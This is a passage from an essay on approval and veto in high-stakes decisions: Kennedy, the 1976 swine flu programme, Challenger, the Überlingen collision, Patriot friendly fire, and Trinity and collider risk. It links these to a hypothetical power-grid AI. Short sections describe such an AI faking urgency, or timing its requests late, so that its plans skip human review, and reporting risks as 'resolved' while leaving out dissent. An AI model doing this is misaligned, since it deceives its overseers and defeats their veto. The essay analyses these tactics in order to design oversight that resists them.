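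A better defence of Kennedy relies only on what he knew. When forecasters may be missing something important, it helps to choose an action that leaves other actions available. Kennedy could still order an air strike after starting a blockade, and he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to keep that option open. He couldn't have taken back an air strike. But the Chiefs correctly warned that waiting would give Soviet crews time to get more missiles ready.

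### Ford and the swine flu vaccine

In January 1976 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some of them had swine flu. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, including 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the health secretary, reports that investigators found 13 sick men at Fort Dix and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. The investigators found no human outbreak anywhere else in the world.

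The CDC's advisers met on 10 March. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs and needed months to make enough. The advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible and that people under 50 had no specific protection, so they favoured making vaccine for everyone. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they didn't discuss these figures at the meeting.

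One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to wait for further evidence before injecting 200 million people. He made the point so mildly that other committee members later only vaguely remembered something about "stockpiling". The committee never settled whether to store the vaccine until the virus reappeared or use it as soon as it was ready.

The unspoken odds mattered a great deal for that question. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 Americans without any vaccination. Vaccinating everyone beforehand would save 50,000 of them, and stockpiling would save 30,000, because some people would get their injections too late. (These figures are invented.) Vaccinating early then saves an extra 20,000 lives if the pandemic comes:

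| Chance of a pandemic | Extra lives saved on average by vaccinating early |
|---|---|
| 2% | 400 |
| 5% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 |

If the side effects of vaccinating everyone were as bad as 1,000 deaths, early vaccination would be right if the chance of a pandemic were 20 percent and wrong if it were 2 percent. To decide, a president needs to know the odds and that stockpiling the vaccine is an option.

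Three of Neustadt and Fineberg's chapters, "Sencer Decides", "Cooper Endorses" and "Ford Announces", follow the plan up to the president. David Sencer ran the CDC, and Theodore Cooper was the senior health official above him. On 24 March Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had each developed a polio vaccine. He asked whether anyone disagreed with the plan and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody came forward, and he announced the programme that day.

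Ford was right to ask, but an expert who thought a pandemic had a 5 percent chance could still support making the vaccine and so stay silent. Ford would have learned more by asking each expert how likely a pandemic was and what evidence would make them stop. Those questions aren't obvious to a newcomer. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977 and had to decide whether to release some of the same vaccine, wrote that he knew so little that he found it hard even to work out what to ask.

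The experts' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because they relied on the same few facts and theories. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading specialist, had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, based on outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Some advisers also hoped the programme would show the country the value of preventive medicine. Neustadt and Fineberg's list of the affair's main features includes overconfidence in theories built on thin evidence and the zeal of health professionals "to make their lay superiors do right".

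Ford's approval gave the programme authority and helped it get $135 million from Congress. It doesn't seem to have added information or corrected any mistake. His values made little difference either, since he and his advisers both wanted to protect public health. But his public commitment made the programme harder to reconsider. *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, treats it as too obvious to state that Ford should not have been the programme's public face.

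The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated between 1 October, when vaccination began, and 16 December, when the government suspended the programme. Doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Later research put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all.

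That doesn't prove Ford was wrong. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, nine out of ten such programmes would end without one. Ordering the vaccine in March was reasonable, because a later order would have arrived too late. Committing in March to injecting everyone is harder to defend, because that decision could have waited until the vaccine was ready. By October, more than seven months had passed since the Fort Dix outbreak without an epidemic, but nobody had agreed in advance how many months without one would justify stopping.

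### Challenger and the burden of proof

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's launch. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C).

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reported that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch and that obeying it might mean waiting until April.

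Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw they weren't getting through. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission traced the accident to failed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster.

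The engineers had better evidence than they presented. During the teleconference, people compared the temperatures of the seven earlier flights on which O-rings had shown heat damage. Four had been cold and three warm, including one at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. After the accident, the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
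|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Damage also isn't the same as failure, and all 24 flights had returned. Still, the pattern was a good reason not to launch at a temperature more than 20 degrees colder than any before. An approver who knew nothing about rockets could have helped by asking about the flights that had no damage.

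Boisjoly admitted that night that he couldn't put a number on his concerns. Normally that would have been a reason to wait, because Thiokol usually had to convince NASA that a launch was safe. Lund testified that the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he didn't notice the change until days later.

A shift like this can reverse a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. Suppose everyone on the call thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing the shuttle. NASA would keep it on the ground if the rule were to launch only when 99 percent sure of safety, but would let it fly if the rule were to stop only when 90 percent sure of disaster. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the chance of disaster is between 1 and 90 percent, a range that covers most honest doubts.

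The proof that Boisjoly felt he had to find didn't exist. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to him that five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. NASA also didn't need proof to justify a short delay. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. If losing the shuttle and its crew was a thousand times as bad as a day's delay, an extra risk of one in a thousand was enough reason to wait.

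The burden of proof matters more when the approver doesn't understand the plan well. The power grid engineer can't predict how a cascade will spread, so she can't prove that the AI's plan will end in disaster. If her refusal counts only when she can prove it, she has no veto in practice. Putting the burden on the AI protects her as long as refusing is fairly safe, as it was at the Challenger launch. But that rule can also cause a disaster if the grid collapses while the AI is gathering proof.

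### What NASA's senior officials heard

After the accident, the commission's chairman asked four senior officials whether they had known before the launch about Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. They included the launch director, Gene Thomas, and the two men at the top of the approval process, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore.

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called Aldrich and told him that rough seas were driving back the ships that recovered used boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he had no need to pass that issue on because Thiokol and his own level of management had resolved it.

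Information about the O-rings had been getting lost for months. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and none of Moore, Aldrich or Thomas knew about the restriction or the waivers. The approval papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick and didn't mention the O-ring problem.

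Thomas testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. They may well be right, though this is easy to say after a disaster. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, did hear about the objection. At 5 a.m., Reinartz and Mulloy told him that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone had since agreed to launch. Lucas saw the company's signed recommendation and didn't object. He told the commission that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the launch officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

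Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. If Moore had received the same short summary, he might have approved the launch too. Both men needed to know who still disagreed and why. An AI that reports "risk identified and resolved" to its approver leaves that out, even if every word is true. The organisation could require the AI to attach the strongest remaining objection, preferably in the words of the person or system that raised it.

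### Vaughan's rival explanation

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and pressure from NASA. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes.

Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damage they would once have found alarming, justifying each step with tests and calculations. She called this the normalization of deviance. NASA also expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, so Boisjoly's worry about black soot between the rings looked weak by the standards that everyone, including the engineers,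 normally used.

The commission's own evidence fits much of this account. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When it did, managers raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Mulloy explained that the worst erosion on this type of joint had been 0.053 inches, while a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had still sealed in a test. He considered that a comfortable safety margin. Feynman compared continuing to fly with O-ring erosion to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next one seem less risky.

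The commission and Vaughan point to different remedies. If managers recognised a serious danger and kept quiet, a rule that forces them to report objections would help. But if they thought the matter was closed, they would follow the rule and report it as closed. An approver who had spent years in the same organisation might accept their judgement for the same reasons, so NASA would have needed someone from outside with the authority to ask for the data and stop the launch.

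Both explanations are probably partly right. The testimony about the reversed burden of proof is strong evidence of pressure that night. But pressure from one phone call can't explain years of accepting more and more damage.

### Comparing the three decisions

| | Cuba | Swine flu | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts knew | How to attack the missile sites | How flu viruses change and spread | How the seals had behaved on earlier flights |
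| What they lacked | The warheads and the number of Soviet troops | Whether the virus would spread, and the vaccine's rare side effect | A comparison with the undamaged flights |
| What the approver could add | How to weigh nuclear war, Berlin and the allies | A demand for odds and a date to reconsider | A safety standard and an outside view |
| What sign-off changed | It prevented an immediate air strike | It added authority, money and commitment | It let the launch proceed without the engineers' objections |

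Kennedy's sign-off was the only one that clearly changed the outcome. He had several options and heard LeMay's objections to his preferred one firsthand. Ford received a single plan that the officials below him had already settled on. Moore and Aldrich had the power to stop the launch but didn't know there was a dispute.

Asking for dissent was not enough in either of the later cases. Near the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the decision to launch, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide. Ford also heard no objections when he asked for them. Both leaders asked after the group had agreed on an answer, when speaking up meant reopening the whole decision. A leader who asks for separate written estimates before the discussion is more likely to learn that one adviser puts the chance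 at 2 percent and another at 20.

The outcomes are a poor guide to how well people decided. If Challenger had landed safely, launching it would still have been a bad decision, because NASA took a large and poorly understood risk to avoid a short delay. If a pandemic had arrived in November 1976, Ford would have looked far-sighted, although his programme would still have had no plan for stopping. Kennedy's choice was reasonable given what he knew, but it could have ended in war.

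We can't learn from these cases how often leaders should overrule experts. Kennedy's decision to overrule his generals went well, and seven people died after Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. We know both stories because the stakes and consequences were so large. Few people write about a manager who dismissed an engineer's warning before a flight that landed safely, or a leader who rejected a good plan whose lost benefits nobody noticed. Judging from famous cases repeats the mistake of the Challenger teleconference, where people looked only at the flights with damage. The emergency-room study drew on thousands of ordinary hospital decisions, but nobody has comparable records of presidents overruling their generals.

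## Collision avoidance and missile defence: when there is no time to ask

Pilots on a collision course and crews under missile attack may have less than a minute to decide, whereas Kennedy had days to question his advisers and NASA could have held Challenger until the afternoon. In 2002 an airliner's crew overrode a correct instruction from its collision avoidance system. The following year, missile crews went along with a wrong assessment by their missile defence system.

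### Paired orders

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and works independently of ground controllers. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS first warns pilots of "traffic" roughly 20 to 48 seconds before a possible collision. Roughly 15 to 35 seconds before, it issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend".

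The TCAS computers on the two aircraft coordinate their first orders, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". They usually send the higher aircraft up so that the flight paths don't cross. TCAS can't fly the aircraft itself, so in practice its order needs the cooperation of the pilot, who has to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

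A Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was crossing its path at the same height, 36,000 feet, near the German town of Überlingen. Air traffic controllers in Zurich were handling both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what followed.

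One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put his radar into a fallback mode without its visual collision warning and switched off the main phone lines. He was also guiding a late Airbus from a second screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times but couldn't get through.

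The times below come from the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; only the Boeing's crew obeys |
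| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the discussion ended when the controller gave a second instruction.

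The controller had worse information than TCAS did. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600. He also told them it was on their right when it was on their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus.

The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night they had nothing to judge its height against. The BFU concludes that a pilot who receives a TCAS order has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

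Either set of instructions could have worked if both crews had followed it. Simulations showed that the first TCAS orders would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller's plan would probably have worked too, because the Tupolev would have passed 1,110 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. The instructor's choice was fatal because the Boeing was already carrying out the other half of the TCAS plan. The BFU thinks he may not have known that there was another half. Vetoing one part of a coordinated plan can make things worse than approving or refusing all of it.

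He had some excuse, because the Tupolev's manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, though it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. Russia argued, in a statement printed in the report's appendices, that the controller's false information had misled the crew. It added that the Boeing's pilots could have avoided the collision because they had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. But that would have meant disobeying TCAS, and two crews improvising separately might still have collided.

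TCAS also had a flaw. If one crew disobeys, the system can reverse both orders, but the version in use wouldn't do this while the aircraft remained within 100 feet of each other in height. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident at Yaizu in Japan. Engineers had developed a correction before Überlingen, and according to simulations it would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversed order. The European Union (2025) now requires the corrected version or a newer system on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes.

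### A narrower veto for pilots

Before the accident, the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use their own judgement when TCAS gave an order. In October 2002 BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller disagreed. ICAO changed its procedures along those lines. Pilots must now follow the order at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

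The pilot can still refuse in cases such as a climb the aircraft can't safely make. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". This puts the burden on the person who refuses, whereas the Challenger engineers needed it to fall on those who wanted to launch. It is reasonable here because refusing is usually more dangerous than complying, and an unnecessary climb does little harm.

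### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

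The second was an American F/A-18, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

The operators in the Tornado case had a veto but little information to base it on. The control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery could also send a coded signal asking an aircraft to identify itself as a friend, but the Tornado didn't answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring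 battery.

US Central Command found, according to FlightGlobal, that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The army's training encouraged automation bias because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but taught them little about recognising false alarms.

The operators might have made better use of the fact that almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. A system that caught every missile but misclassified one friendly flight in 4,000 would have produced about ten false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why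 Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British.

Petrov reasoned this way when he doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. A radar crew that expects to die within a minute will struggle to do the same, but the people who wrote the rules had months. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

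The Defense Science Board called for more operator control of Patriot, while the BFU wanted pilots to have less discretion over whether to follow TCAS. Both recommendations make sense, because TCAS had better information than the pilot and obeying it needlessly would have done little harm, whereas Patriot's information was poor for the conditions and firing needlessly killed people. But more control would have helped the Tornado only if the operators also had a better view of the airspace or more time. The British inquiry thought that delaying the launch would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

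### The cost of waiting

Whether to ask first depends partly on how quickly the chance to act disappears. Suppose it disappears at a constant rate λ, so that if it still exists, the probability of losing it in the next short time dt is λ·dt. The probability S that it still exists then satisfies dS/dt = −λS. Since S starts at 1, it is e^(−λT) after a wait of length T, so waiting loses, on average, a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the benefit.

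Let V₀ be the average result of acting at once, and V₁ the average result with the approver's veto if the chance survives the wait. Doing nothing counts as zero. The veto is expected to save V₁ − V₀, while waiting loses V₁·(1 − e^(−λT)). Asking is better than acting at once as long as the saving is larger than the loss. If V₀ is positive, this holds when

T < (1/λ)·ln(V₁/V₀)

Suppose a collision-avoidance order gains 100 if it is right, which it is 99 percent of the time, and loses 100 if it is wrong. Acting at once is worth 98 on average. A perfect approver would raise that to 99 by blocking the wrong orders. But if the chance to escape lasts 20 seconds on average and the approver takes 10 seconds to answer, waiting loses 39 percent of the benefit. Asking her is worthwhile only if she answers within about a fifth of a second.

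Suppose the grid AI proposes to permanently dismantle an old connection to the north as part of a rebuild. A contractor's offer stays open for 200 days on average, and the engineer needs 10 days to study the plan. Nine in ten such plans are sound and gain 100, and the tenth loses 500, so acting at once gains 40 on average. If she catches 80 percent of the bad plans and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the sound ones, her veto raises the average gain to 71.

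| | Collision order | Dismantling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the chance disappears | 20 seconds | 200 days |
| Time needed for approval | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| Share of the benefit lost by waiting | 39% | 5% |
| Loss from waiting | 39 | 3.5 |
| What the veto saves | 1 | 31 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 0.2 seconds | 115 days |

The two columns differ in their mix of good and bad proposals as well as in urgency. If the 20-second decision had the same mix as the dismantling plan, waiting 10 seconds would lose about 28 and the veto would still save 31, so a machine that is often wrong can be worth checking even when the decision has to be made in seconds.

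If V₀ is negative, acting without approval is worse than doing nothing, so no deadline can justify it. V₀ was negative in the earlier table of approvers, where always acting did worse than never acting.

The constant rate is a simplification, because two aircraft approaching each other have a more definite deadline. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the rate TCAS first orders, gains 25 feet per second, so ten seconds of discussion leaves it about 250 feet lower than if it had climbed at once. The formula also leaves out what people learn just by waiting, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

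### Approving the rule in advance

When there is no time to ask about each action, people can approve a rule beforehand, which is called pre-authorisation. One example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on American fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose their bearings, concentrate too hard on a target or faint during a tight turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

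After years of flight tests, officials and engineers approved the one manoeuvre the system may perform and the conditions that trigger it, so nobody approves the manoeuvre when it happens. They also decided that the system must not get in the pilot's way, so it acts only at the last moment, by which time a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so. A conscious pilot can override the recovery or switch the system off.

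The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. By the early 2020s, the Air Force judged that the system had saved about ten F-16s and their pilots from crashing, and the total has probably grown since. In 2016, a student pilot fainted during a training flight over Arizona and could not have answered a request for approval. His aircraft dived, and his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system pulled the aircraft up.

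Pre-authorisation keeps some of the functions of sign-off. People can still contribute their values, which is easy here because almost everyone would accept an interrupted manoeuvre to avoid a crash. They have time to follow a proper procedure and consult the pilots who bear the risk. The officials who approved the rule can also answer for it, and are better placed to do so than a pilot with two seconds to react.

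The pilot's new information is harder to preserve, because he can use it only if he is awake and quick enough to override the system. Catching errors becomes mainly the testers' job, and they catch only the kinds of error they thought to test for. For example, a terrain map may not show a newly built tower.

The Patriot crew was also following a rule that commanders had approved in advance, which allowed firing at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The rule failed because it didn't protect a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile and couldn't identify itself. Avoiding the ground is an easier problem, because the ground doesn't move and can't be a friendly aircraft mistaken for a threat.

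A rule for unforeseen situations should therefore permit only actions that do little harm when the rule is wrong. On the grid, the engineer's company could authorise the AI to make temporary power cuts without asking, but not to destroy the equipment that connects the north. If the temporary cuts slow the cascade, they lower λ and give the engineer time to consider the permanent cut.

### When the AI claims there is no time

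An exception for emergencies gives an AI a reason to claim there is an emergency. In the dismantling example, the engineer should take her 10 days to check the plan if the offer will last 200 days on average. But the AI could falsely tell her the offer will last only 15, without lying about the plan itself. Waiting would then appear to lose about 35, more than the 31 her veto saves, so she would let the plan go ahead unchecked.

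The AI could also create a real emergency by asking for approval late. If it predicts the grid better than the engineer does, it should usually see a deadline coming first, so a sudden request with no earlier warning is a reason for suspicion. It isn't proof, because even a good forecaster can fail to predict a lightning strike.

A false claim of urgency can also be an honest mistake. The Patriot crew would have had a minute to save themselves if the Tornado had been a missile, but it was an aircraft returning to land, so they had no deadline. The misclassification produced both the wrong target and the false urgency, so the apparent shortage of time was not an independent reason to fire.

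Suppose the engineer can't check a claim of urgency, and acting on it gains 100 if the emergency is real and loses 500 if it isn't. She should then act only if the claim is more than five-sixths likely to be true. She may not be able to estimate that likelihood from past experience, because a rule that lets urgent plans skip approval will attract more false claims. If she always refuses claims she can't check, an AI gains nothing by inventing them.

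But she will also refuse in real emergencies. If acting in a real one would prevent a nationwide blackout and gain 5000, the claim needs only about a 9 percent chance of being true to justify approval, so automatic refusal is hard to defend. If the default is terrible, the AI also gains bargaining power, as the agency did when it proposed its budget.

Refusal is therefore a good default only where the organisation has made its consequences bearable in advance. It would help to let the AI make temporary cuts without permission and to have a separate instrument that measures how fast the cascade is spreading. The engineer could then refuse a supposedly urgent permanent cut-off, and people in the north would lose power for some hours rather than permanently.

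## The Trinity test and particle colliders: who may accept a risk for everyone

If the grid company lets its AI disconnect the north, the people there bear most of the risk without having had a say. Physicists have faced an extreme version of this problem. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, and before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008, a few experts had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the world. They concluded each time that it wouldn't. But knowing that a risk is small doesn't by itself give anyone the right to take it for everyone else.

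### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to work out how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic bomb would be hotter than anything on earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

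Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, checked whether the nuclei could get close enough to fuse. He said in an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) that he had found it "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced the others. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the danger appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

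Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later worked the problem out in detail. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates for burning nitrogen. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei fuse every time they collide hard enough. The air still lost energy faster than it produced it at every temperature.

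At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). That thin margin applies only at tens of billions of degrees or more, far hotter than any bomb could make the air. The heat would also have to fill a ball of air 57 metres in radius, because fast particles from the fusion travel about that far before stopping. Heating that much air would take more than a million times the energy of the first test.

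The surviving report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it may differ from the reasoning people relied on in 1945. It says that a more complex kind of burning remained a distant possibility and that the argument lacked good experimental support. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the scientists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

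Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" in 1991 and said it hadn't crossed his mind at the test. Wellerstein suspects Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down how much people had worried. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

### Three in a million

The story that Compton accepted a definite chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 Sunday magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck claimed that Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

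Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was never such a threshold, because ignition was impossible. Nautilus also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number is therefore poor evidence of what anyone decided.

Even a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have mattered. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Compton's knowledge of physics gave him no special authority to decide whether the bomb was worth that risk.

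The benefits had also changed by the time of the test. Compton and Oppenheimer continued in 1942 because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, although the war with Japan continued. Anyone who had accepted a small risk to prevent a German bomb had reason to reconsider.

### Who approved the test

The army set off the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Two presidents had approved it, but neither had signed an order for it, as Anders (1988) shows in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*.

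On 30 December 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, met President Roosevelt for about half an hour. They discussed a leak of atomic information to France, uranium supplies and Soviet spying. Roosevelt also approved a progress report from August, which said it would "probably be desirable" to test one type of bomb before using it. Anders thinks they probably never discussed the test.

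President Truman met the same two men on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after taking office. He read in a memorandum that this type of bomb would be ready for a test in early July, asked some questions and didn't object. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

The documents Anders describes deal with how the bomb worked, how powerful it might be and when it would be ready. He mentions nothing in them about igniting the air. Someone may still have told the presidents about that risk, but his account gives no reason to think that either of them knowingly accepted it.

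Nobody asked the people who lived near the site, or the rest of the world, whether they accepted the risk. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) cites a record of an army evacuation detachment, so the planners took the danger to residents seriously, but the army did not warn them about the test. Ord says it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists' desire to get the bomb for their country made wishful thinking more likely.

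Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently. Both teams would have made the answer more reliable. But their members would still have been scientists inside the project, so they couldn't have accepted the risk for anyone outside it.

### The safety of colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. At the laboratory's request, the physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek reviewed this and other disaster scenarios. They found the theoretical case against a dangerous strangelet compelling. They also pointed out that cosmic rays,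 fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

A second team, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used evidence from space to put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million, and suggested that this was reassuring enough by itself. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With six billion people, that limit allows for up to 120 deaths on average. It was only an upper limit, so the true risk could have been zero. But a laboratory would not normally get permission for an experiment if it could promise only that no more than 120 people would die on average.

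Kent derived a stricter limit from how governments regulate radiation. To be consistent with those rules, the risk of catastrophe could be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion, even if future generations were given no weight. If RHIC ran for ten years, the second team's limit would be about two million times higher than Kent's.

Scientists normally ignore an idea that has only a 1 percent chance of being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that this habit is unsafe here, because even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is alarming when everyone could die. Somebody therefore has to play devil's advocate against the case for safety.

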